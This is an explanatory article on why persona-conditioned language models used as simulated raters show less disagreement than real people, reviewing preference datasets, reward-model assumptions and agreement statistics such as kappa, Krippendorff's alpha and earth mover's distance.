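# Why simulated users disagree less than real ones: the pull of language models toward their default preferences

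## What are simulated users, and when is their disagreement too small?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to answer as a particular person would. The instruction includes a profile of that person (many papers call it a persona), which may be a few demographic labels or a long life story. Social scientists ask simulated users to fill in surveys, companies ask them about products, and chatbot developers ask them to choose between two answers and keep the choices as training data. Real people disagree when they do any of these things. In several studies, simulated users disagree less, even when their profiles differ widely, and their choices often match those the model makes with no profile. The consequences are clearest in chatbot training, which relies on recorded choices.

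### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a judge chose. The judge may be a paid rater, a simulated user or a model with no profile. Suppose the prompt asks whether to lend money to a brother. One answer recommends a written agreement, and the other recommends treating the money as a gift. A rater who picks the written agreement produces one preference pair.

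Developers collect many thousands of these and train a reward model on them, which is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until chosen answers tend to outscore rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of about 0.85 means that judges pick the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving far from its earlier behaviour. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes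 this procedure and a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which is based on the same formula but trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A base model has been trained only to continue text. Further training, usually including some of this kind, turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which is meant to follow instructions and please raters.

Simulated users are appealing because human raters are slow and cost money. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) notes that survey fieldwork takes months and thousands of dollars, while a model can in principle approximate the result in minutes. For preference data, another advantage is that a simulated rater will still be available next year to judge a new chatbot.

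### How the PERSONA testbed makes preference data

An earlier dataset, PRISM, records the choices of real people from many countries on contentious topics, but a researcher with a new model cannot ask the same people to judge its answers. Mainly for this reason, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) built *PERSONA*, a public testbed for methods that try to serve people with conflicting values. They replaced the people with 1,586 profiles and produced 317,200 feedback pairs from 3,868 prompts.

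The profiles start from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. OpenAI's GPT-4 checked each combination of attributes for contradictions and removed about 8.5% of them. The team drew personality scores at random from published frequencies, added values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had written by hand, and had GPT-4 fill in open-ended parts such as lifestyle. The prompts came from PRISM. The team dropped very short entries and entries that were not questions, then GPT-4 removed those it classed as uncontroversial, leaving 3,868 of the original 8,011.

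Each profile received 200 preference pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 answered the prompt without seeing the profile, then saw the profile and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. The dataset lists the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. No judge compared the two at this stage. Castricato and colleagues assumed that a person would always prefer the version written for them. When they later gave such pairs to a role-playing GPT-4 judge, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

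By design, every profile rejects the model's ordinary answer. Two profiles also almost never judge the same two texts, so the pairs can't be used to measure how often two users would disagree on the same item. The 96% is weaker support than it looks, because a judge with the profile in its prompt may simply recognise the answer that echoes the profile.

To check the models against people, the team had 80 participants each imitate one of 20 profiles on ten questions, then compared the majority choice for each profile with the models' choices. For GPT-4, agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But the participants were acting, so a student in her twenties and a model could give the same answers for a retired farmer because they share a stereotype of farmers. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the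 feedback does not mimic real preferences and note that the profiles cover only the United States.

Teams can download profiles instead of building their own. The best-known collection is PersonaHub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) derived from web text in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They asked a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each passage, and it returned descriptions of a sentence or two, such as one of a paediatric nurse who gives injections to children. To include people who leave few traces online, they then asked who has a close relationship with each person described. Deleting near-duplicates left about 1.016 billion descriptions. They released 200,000 at first and added 370 million expert profiles in February 2025.

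Ge and colleagues built PersonaHub to produce varied synthetic text, such as mathematics problems set in many trades, so it does not mirror the population of any country. They deleted descriptions that were too similar in wording or meaning, but two descriptions that differ in both may still lead a model to the same choice. Later collections are larger. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, about one for every living person, with a scheme of 1,290 attributes. Smaller collections track real populations more closely. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) draws 1,000 adult profiles from a set based on US census statistics and simulates their conversations with an assistant to obtain preference data. The size of a collection does not show whether its profiles change the model's choices.

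### The model without a profile

To find out whether a profile changes a model's answers, researchers ask the same model the same question with no profile. The model without a profile is called the unconditioned model, and its choice, or the spread of its choices over many attempts, is its default preference. The comparison is fair only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses a matched control, a prompt that is identical except that the demographic clauses are removed.

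In PERSONA, the rejected answers come from the model without a persona, and Castricato and colleagues treat them as a proxy for a "representative" user. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, citing experiments and theory which suggest that default answers lean towards the majority opinion. They expect profiles to help most on questions that divide people, where the model has to depart from its default, and to do harm on questions with one dominant answer, where extra details can only push the model away from a good guess.

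### Three ways for disagreement to go missing

The plainest case is a return to the default, in which simulated users with different profiles all choose what the model would have chosen without a profile. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, came close to showing this with choices between visual designs. They took 29 real preference tests with 2,073 participants and had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants' choices, once from a detailed description of the audience (age, education, personality, experience) and once from a generic description without these details. The two sets of simulated choices were nearly alike, and they differed detectably from the real choices in 44% of tasks with the detailed description and 46% with the generic one. Each prompt described a whole audience rather than one person, so the comparison is only indirect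 evidence about individual profiles. All three researchers are also affiliated with the research arm of UXtweak, which runs a user-testing platform.

Simulated users can also settle on a common answer that is not the default. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that on half of its survey questions, a model's claims for people of different demographics all expressed the same view. Without also running the model without a persona, we can't tell whether such a view is the default or a product of the role-play. Answers can also cluster in the middle of a rating scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues asked simulated shoppers how likely they were to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or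 5, while most real shoppers had answered 4 or 5.

With no demographic details, one of the two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave 4s and 5s much as the real shoppers did, which suggests that 3 was not its default. But the comparison is not direct, because in that run the model wrote its opinion in words and the researchers converted the words into a rating by their similarity to reference statements. The same conversion removed most of the crowding among simulated shoppers with profiles, so much of the problem came from asking the model for only a number.

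Exaggerated differences between groups are harder to spot, because the panel as a whole still disagrees. Suppose a panel of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans judges one preference pair. In the real panel, 60% of the Democrats and 40% of the Republicans choose answer A. In the simulated panel, every Democrat chooses A and every Republican chooses B. Both panels split 50 to 50, so the totals don't reveal the problem. But two real Democrats drawn at random differ 48% of the time, while two simulated Democrats never differ.

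Surveys show a milder form of this on a large scale. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the respondents' answers. The spread of answers within a party shrank in every combination they tested, and for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol it fell to 0.41 of the human level. That model answered all of a person's questions in a single call, which may have pushed it towards a consistent party line, so its figure does not isolate the effect of the model.

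Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with other models. Political leaning accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67% of the variation in simulated answers. The more capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one. Both studies used survey questions, and political leaning may matter much less when people choose between two chatbot answers about bread-making.

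### Why the loss matters for training

Standard reward training has no place for disagreement between people. Li and colleagues state the assumption behind it as preference uniformity: for every user $u$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

so that knowing who is judging adds nothing to knowing the prompt and the answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) still describes a single reward function for all annotators as the classical formulation. Many teams go further and discard the split before training starts, since, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes, it is standard to reduce several raters' labels to the majority vote.

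Suppose 70 of 100 raters always prefer the written loan agreement and 30 always prefer the gift. Li and colleagues prove that the standard reward model, if it fits its data perfectly, reproduces the vote share, so it gives every rater a 0.7 probability of preferring the agreement. This prediction is off by 0.3 for each rater in the majority and by 0.7 for each rater in the minority. If the minority shrinks to 10 raters, the error for each of them grows to 0.9. A chatbot that maximizes the model's score will recommend the agreement to all 100 raters.

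A vote of 70 to 30 could come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or from 100 people with the same taste who each waver, and the count alone can't distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the labels but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity. A developer who keeps the raters' identities can look for groups, and Li and colleagues propose a method that learns a separate adjustment for each user.

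If 100 simulated users replace the raters and all choose the agreement, the uniform assumption fits the data exactly. Separate adjustments for each user would not improve the fit, so a developer could reasonably conclude that one reward model is enough. The 30 people who would have objected are missing from the data. If the simulated users instead split into exaggerated camps, the developer would see that users differ but could wrongly conclude that party is nearly all one needs to know about them.

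### Too small compared with whom?

Simulated users are often right to agree. If a prompt asks for the boiling point of water, for example, they should all prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Li and colleagues accept the assumption of uniform preferences for matters such as factuality and safety, but object to it where tastes vary, as with style. Disagreement among simulated users is therefore too small only if it is smaller than among real people who answered the same items. Those people form the human reference panel. Residual homogeneity is how much more simulated users with different profiles agree with each other than comparable members of that panel do. It can be zero even when every simulated user makes the same choice, if real people also answer alike.

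Simulated users can also disagree more than real ones, depending on how the model is prompted. Kuric and colleagues measured the spread of choices by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same design and 1 when the choices divide evenly. Real participants averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.28 when it played one person at a time and 0.93 when a single prompt described the whole audience.

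A simulated panel can match the total disagreement of a human panel even if its members don't differ from one another. If every simulated user answered by flipping a fair coin, the panel would split about evenly on every pair. This is within-profile noise, meaning that the same profile gives different answers when asked again. Developers who want to represent different people need between-profile disagreement, which persists when each person answers twice. Real raters are also inconsistent, so both quantities have to be measured in the human reference panel too. One of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used makes this possible, because most of its 622 respondents answered the same questions again ten days later.

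## How much do real people disagree about which answer is better?

A human reference panel requires at least two people judging the same answers and a record of who made each judgment. Most preference datasets lack one or both.

### Datasets that keep raters apart

PRISM, from which the PERSONA testbed took its prompts, is the best-known record of individual preferences about chatbot answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then held about six conversations each on topics they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because participants wrote their own prompts, hardly any two rated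 the same texts, so PRISM can show that individuals differ but can't directly give a rate of agreement.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States judge each of 350 chatbot conversations. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. The people talking to the chatbot had been trying to provoke it, and the raters marked whether each conversation was harmful, biased or misleading. The data measure disagreement about safety, which may differ from disagreement about which of two answers is better.

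The Community Alignment dataset comes closest to what we need for comparing real people with simulated judges. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four answers, and for 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same four answers. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

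Many studies of simulated users rely on surveys instead. OpinionQA takes its questions and human answers from national opinion surveys in the United States, and researchers use it to compare a model's answers with those of demographic groups. The World Values Survey has tracked values across many countries for decades. Political scientists derived two main dimensions from it, traditional versus secular values and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Respondents in both sources choose among fixed options and never see a chatbot's answer, so their opinions are only an indirect guide to which chatbot answers they would prefer. In PRISM, participants said in advance how important qualities such as creativity were, but these statements correlated only weakly with how they rated those qualities in their conversations.

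### How far tastes diverge

Before they saw any answers, PRISM participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed more about whether it should reflect their values. The average score was 54 and the standard deviation was 26, so opinions covered most of the scale.

Participants agreed only partly on which model was best. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of receiving the top rating when it appeared among four. Random choice would give 25%, so people share some taste, but more than half the time a participant preferred another model. Some of this disagreement comes from the topics, since each person rated answers to a different question. However, Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who had asked almost the same thing, including seven religious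 and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists, and individuals still differed within these groups.

A later experiment suggests that the shared part is large. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants about two years later and had them talk to several models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everybody's pooled ratings, and another also learned an adjustment for each person. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points above the generic one and the personal model 5.78 points above it, so three quarters of the improvement came without any knowledge of the individual. Tastes may still differ more than the small remainder suggests because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, people who return to their old topics may get answers suited to them from the pooled model anyway.

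Disagreement also depends heavily on which answers people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, nationally representative of the same five countries, on 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, participants saw two answers written for opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced answer and the default answer of a Llama model. For example, one answer might offer religious comfort to someone coping with a loss, and another might offer secular comfort. In every country, participants' average choices spread widely around the balanced midpoint. Some of that spread is chance, because each person saw only 20 prompts, so a position on one value dimension probably rests on about seven choices.

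The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a region that contained only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four answers independently, usually none of them expressed traditional values. A devout rater and an atheist choosing among four secular answers may well agree on the best one, which wouldn't reveal how much they disagree about religion. To avoid this, the team had a model write all four Community Alignment answers for a prompt's first turn, one as a default answer and the other three with diverse values in mind. This makes real disagreement easier to detect, but it probably also produces more disagreement than ordinary preference pairs would.

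### One user's ranking against everyone's

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The votes produce an overall ranking of models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, asked how well that ranking describes individual users. Of 13,383 users, 115 had cast at least 25 votes. The researchers computed a separate ranking for each of these 115 and correlated it with the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

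Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models in two ways. Elo, a method from chess, starts every model at the same score and adjusts the scores a little after each vote. With Elo, the correlation averaged 0.43. The Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward training, finds the strengths that best fit all of a user's votes at once, and with it the correlation averaged 0.04. The Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1 for 66 users (57%), whose rankings they describe as statistically indistinguishable from a random order.

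The 0.1 cut-off is not a statistical test, however. When the team tested each user separately, 9.6% had a significant correlation under Bradley-Terry and 42.6% under Elo. With about 20 models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.45 to be significant, so a user could agree with much of the common ranking and still fail the test.

Much of the Bradley-Terry result could come from the small number of votes per user. Each vote involves two models, so a user with 25 votes spread over 20 models judges each model two or three times. A model that happens to win both of its votes gets an extreme strength estimate and can rank above one that won nine out of ten. Elo reduces this effect because a model with two votes can't move far from its starting score. Both calculations used the same users and votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the method.

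Gârbacea and colleagues instead attribute the gap to individual taste, which they think Bradley-Terry picks up and Elo averages away. One could check this by inventing users who vote according to the overall ranking, giving them as many votes as the real users, and computing their correlations. If the invented users' correlations also came out near 0.04, that figure would be almost no evidence about individual taste. The study's confidence intervals apply to the average over users, so they don't show how stable any one person's ranking is.

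There is some evidence of real differences between the users. The team predicted each user's model scores from the topics and style of the user's questions. The error was 35% lower under Elo, and 12% lower under Bradley-Terry, than when they predicted the average scores for everyone. The true gains are probably smaller, because the validation set had only 18 users and the team also used them to choose the predictor's design. Part of the remaining gain could reflect which models are good at which subjects. A programmer and a poet may rank models differently even if they would agree on the better answer to every question.

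### Is the disagreement only noise?

Raters sometimes disagree because they misread, hurry or click at random. If most disagreement came from such errors, developers would be right to average it away, and a simulated panel without it would be better than a human one.

Some disagreement clearly comes from careless rating. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Careful people are inconsistent too. In PRISM-X, participants scored four conversations on a slider and also ranked them. Their highest-scored model was also their top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones, averaged 0.57. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put about four in five pairs of models in the same order. But scoring and ranking are slightly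 different tasks, and participants did both within minutes, so these figures don't show how consistently people would judge the same pair weeks later.

In 2023, the same participants each wrote a statement about how a model should behave. Shown it two years later, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence about their choices between answers, because people readily endorse their own words, and a wish for honest, polite answers doesn't determine which answer they would choose in most pairs.

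Better evidence comes from testing whether a person's disagreements continue on new items. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained a small Llama model to predict each annotator's labels. One version of the model saw only the text, while another also saw an arbitrary number identifying the annotator. The number considerably improved predictions on texts that the model had not seen in training. Random mistakes could not explain this improvement, because a person's random mistakes on one text don't help predict their labels on another.

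People's ratings can be predictable without reflecting their real preferences. Someone who always clicks the middle option is easy to predict, and so is someone who rates everything one point lower than everybody else. The result rules out pure chance as the explanation, but habit could still contribute.

*Diverging Preferences* sorts 200 cases in which annotators disagreed over two answers, 100 from each of two datasets, by the reason for the disagreement. Many disagreements concerned how to organise an answer, personal taste, or whether and how the model should refuse a request. Attentive people could disagree about these things, although the sorting relies on researchers' reading of the texts. Community Alignment has more direct evidence of people's reasons, since annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

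It is less certain that people's choices follow deeper values. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people differed in how often they picked traditional or secular answers, but their value scores came from those same choices. A stronger test would measure people's values separately and then use them to predict the choices.

### How much do demographic labels explain?

Demographics explain very little of the variation in people's judgments in the studies that have measured it. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed English and Spanish tweets that six people each had labelled as sexist or not. They fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of the tweet from that of the annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variation in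 labels, and the content of the tweet for far more. That variation includes differences between tweets that everyone agrees on, so demographics could explain a larger share of the disagreement between people.

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this more directly. When they gave their model an annotator's age, gender, race and education instead of the identifying number, it predicted that annotator's labels on new texts slightly better than from the text alone. But for annotators who had not appeared in training, these details barely improved its predictions. The earlier gain came mainly from annotators with a rare combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them individually.

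The evidence on preferences between chatbot answers is thinner but points the same way. In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) asked three Llama models to predict which answer PRISM participants had preferred. The models were right 54% to 55% of the time with demographic details and 52% to 54% without them, compared with 50% for guessing. The team deliberately kept pairs on which five automated judges disagreed, so these are hard cases, and a stronger model might get more from the same details.

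If these results hold for preference pairs generally, most disagreement lies within demographic groups, and two retired nurses of the same age, region and party will often choose different answers. Simulations lose this disagreement when all the simulated users in a group choose the same answer.

### What a fair human reference panel needs

The panel has to judge the same answers as the simulated users, see them in a random order, and include enough people for each pair. If 70% of a population prefers an answer, the share in a random sample of ten people will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and in a sample of 100 by about 5. Ten raters per prompt, as in the overlapping part of Community Alignment, are therefore enough to estimate an average over many prompts but not to make a firm claim about one.

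Correcting for noise depends on repeated answers, so each rater also needs a lasting identifier and a good number of items, including some that they judge again later without a reminder of their first choice.

Developers also have to decide which raters to drop without considering how often they disagree with the others. Answering too quickly and failing attention checks are reasonable grounds. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, removed examples with high disagreement before publishing it. Simulated users who agree too much could look normal when compared with human ratings filtered this way.

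Finally, the panel has to resemble the people the simulated users are meant to represent. PRISM has census-based samples for the United Kingdom and the United States, but its participants overall are disproportionately white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a rival dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western tilt and its lack of value diversity. For the second criticism, it cites the team behind Community Alignment, who ran experiments and attributed the lack of diversity to the similarity of the answers that PRISM's models wrote. Recruiting more varied people would not fix this, because they would still be choosing among much the same answers.

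## How is agreement among simulated judges measured?

Researchers measure agreement by recording each judge's answers in a table with a row for every preference pair and a column for every judge. They make one table for the human reference panel and another for the simulated users, then compare the two using a few statistics. No single statistic is enough, and some can hide a large difference between the panels.

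### Picking two judges at random

In an invented example, five real raters and five simulated users judge the same ten preference pairs. The real raters split 3 to 2 on six pairs and 4 to 1 on three, and are unanimous on one. The simulated users split 3 to 2 on one pair and 4 to 1 on two, and are unanimous on seven.

Raw pairwise agreement is the probability that two judges picked at random from a panel chose the same answer. If $n$ judges see preference pair $i$ and $n_{ic}$ of them choose answer $c$, it is

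$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

and the panel's score is the average over all preference pairs. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, gives this formula as a step towards a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. There are ten ways to pick two judges out of five. When the panel splits 3 to 2, three of these picks fall within the majority and one within the minority, so agreement is 4 out of 10.

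| Vote split | Raw pairwise agreement | Top answer's vote share | Effective number of options | Preference pairs, real raters | Preference pairs, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.92 | 6 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.47 | 3 | 2 |
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 7 |
| **Average, real raters** | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.70 | | |
| **Average, simulated users** | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.19 | | |

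Two real raters agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, while two simulated users agree 86% of the time.

The top answer's vote share is the fraction of judges who chose the most popular answer. The effective number of options is

$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c s_c^2}$$

where $s_c$ is the share of judges who chose answer $c$. It equals 1 when everyone chooses the same answer and $K$ when the votes divide evenly among $K$ answers.

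This last measure is most useful when judges have more than two options. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, applied it to a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale. Real respondents effectively used 3.69 of the five points on average, while the models, playing 1,144 profiles, used between 1.36 and 4.49. The model with the lowest figure gave the middle answer 84% of the time. The model with the highest figure spread its answers more widely than people do, but mostly in combinations unlike those of real respondents. Only measures of a whole population's shape can detect that difference.

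The top answer's share and the effective number of options both depend on the size of the panel. Five judges can't split evenly between two answers, so even if they all flip coins, the top answer gets 69% of the votes on average, almost the same as the 70% for the real raters in the example. With 500 coin-flipping judges, it gets about 52%. Comparing 500 simulated users with five real raters on these measures would make the simulated users look more varied than they are. Raw pairwise agreement has the same expected value for any number of judges, although a small panel gives a less precise estimate.

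### Correcting for chance, and when the correction misleads

Since two coin-flippers agree half the time, many researchers subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two judges:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each judge assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For example, if one judge picks the first of two answers 60% of the time and the other judge picks it 70% of the time, $P_e$ is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$.

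Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, which equals one minus the raw pairwise agreement if every judge answered every item. $D_e$ is how often two labels would differ if we drew them at random from the whole table. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that alpha works with any number of judges and with missing answers, and that on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. Alpha uses the same scale as kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement.

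In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0, so two labels drawn at random would differ 44% of the time. The observers differ almost as often, 40% of the time, so alpha is only 0.095. Cohen's kappa for the same labels is 0.091, although James writes that the two measures are equivalent for two judges with no missing labels. They differ because kappa uses each judge's own mix of labels and alpha pools them.

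Both measures can be low despite high agreement when nearly everyone gives the same label. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) give an example in which two raters both say yes to 90 of 100 items and disagree on the other 10. Each rater says yes 95% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance. Their actual agreement is 90%, which gives a kappa of −0.05. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once more than about 60% of the items have the same outcome.

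Simulated users who nearly always choose the default create the same problem, but whether it appears depends on how the researcher labels the choices. In the example, the researcher could randomise the order of the answers and record whether each judge chose the first or the second, so that each label comes up about half the time. Alpha would then be about 0.7 for the simulated users and about 0.05 for the real raters.

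Now suppose the researcher records the same votes as "the default" or "the other answer", and that the default is always the majority's choice. Raw agreement among the simulated users is still 0.86, but 46 of their 50 labels are now "the default", so the expected disagreement drops to 0.15 and alpha falls to 0.07. For the real raters, alpha is −0.12. The simulated users' low alpha means only that their few departures from the default don't cluster on the same preference pairs, not that they vote at random.

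One remedy is to fix chance agreement at one half, which gives $2P_o - 1$, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). PABAK is 0.80 for Shankar and Bangdiwala's two raters. In the worked example, it is 0.72 for the simulated users and 0.04 for the real raters, regardless of how the researcher labels the choices. For two-answer judgments, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't mislead in the way kappa does, but it adds no information beyond raw agreement.

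Recent studies of model judges handle the problem differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and a related coefficient, AC1, instead of kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Raw agreement is the safest main measure for comparing simulated users with real ones, because both panels answer the same items and the human panel shows how much agreement to expect.

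### Agreement with the default

Raw agreement doesn't show which answer the judges agree on. A second statistic, the share of choices equal to the default, does:

$$S = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[v_{ij} = d_i]$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s choice on preference pair $i$, $d_i$ is the unconditioned model's choice, and the sum counts the matches. If the unconditioned model always chooses the majority answer in the example, it matches 70% of the real raters' choices and 92% of the simulated users' choices.

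These figures equal the top answer's vote share only because of that assumption. If five simulated users unanimously reject the default, the top answer's share is 100% and the default's share is 0%. A researcher needs both shares to distinguish a return to the default from agreement on some other answer. The share of real people who choose the default matters too, since it is often a popular answer.

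A single run of the unconditioned model is not a reliable measure of its default. Suppose the model picks answer A 60% of the time and answer B otherwise, and that adding a profile doesn't change these odds. If a researcher treats one run's answer as the default, simulated users will match it only 52% of the time on average. It would look as if the profiles had changed nearly half the choices. Running the unconditioned model repeatedly would reveal the mistake, because its own answers also match each other only 52% of the time.

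In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) reduced this uncertainty by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model give its most probable answer almost every time. They asked six models to judge how relevant documents were to a search query, once with a standard prompt and once in each of five roles, such as a subject expert or a checker of evidence. The labels usually stayed close to those from the standard prompt. Because the roles describe ways of judging rather than individual people, the study is more useful for designing such comparisons than for predicting how real users would differ.

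### Distances between whole distributions

When judges rate answers on a scale or choose among several, a researcher can compare the full spread of human answers with the full spread of simulated ones. On an ordered scale, the usual choice is the earth mover's distance. It is the smallest amount of work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of votes moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. For distributions $p$ and $q$ on a scale with $K$ points, let $F_k$ and $G_k$ be the shares of votes in $p$ and in $q$ that fall on point $k$ or lower. Then

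$$\mathrm{EMD} = |F_1 - G_1| + |F_2 - G_2| + \dots + |F_{K-1} - G_{K-1}|$$

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) converts the earth mover's distance (EMD) between two vote distributions into a similarity score, $s = 1 - \mathrm{EMD}/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of points on the rating scale. The score is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when all the votes in one are at the bottom of the scale and all the votes in the other are at the top.

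One of their examples is an angry Reddit comment about laws that restrict women. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, from 1 to 5. Two men gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. Two women gave it a 1, one a 3 and one a 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the earth mover's distance between their ratings is 1 and their similarity is only 0.75.

Occhipinti and colleagues measure the effect of a profile by taking the model's similarity to a group when given that group's profile and subtracting its similarity without one. A positive difference means that the profile brought the model closer to the people it describes. On the Reddit comment, Llama 70B without a profile put 92% of its probability on ratings of 3 or 4. With a woman's profile, it put 84% on a rating of 1, a shift of more than two steps on average. Yet its similarity to the four women rose only from about 0.64 to 0.67, whereas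 a man's profile raised its similarity to the four men from 0.76 to 0.91. So the distance a profile moves the model is a poor guide to how much it improves the simulation. The example has only four raters in each group, so it isn't evidence about men and women in general.

The Jensen-Shannon distance suits options without an order, such as the four answers in the Community Alignment dataset. It compares each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

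$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If every real rater gives a 3 and every simulated user gives a 4, the distance is 1. If every simulated user gives a 5, it is still 1, but the earth mover's distance doubles from 1 to 2.

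With only two possible answers, the earth mover's distance is the difference between the real and simulated vote shares for either answer. If the real raters split 3 to 2 and the simulated users all pick the majority answer, the earth mover's distance is 0.40 and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.49.

Researchers should calculate these distances for each preference pair and then average them. Suppose real raters split evenly on every pair, while simulated users unanimously pick the first answer on half of the pairs and the second on the rest. Adding up the votes across pairs first gives 50% for each answer in both panels and a distance of zero, even though the panels differ on every pair.

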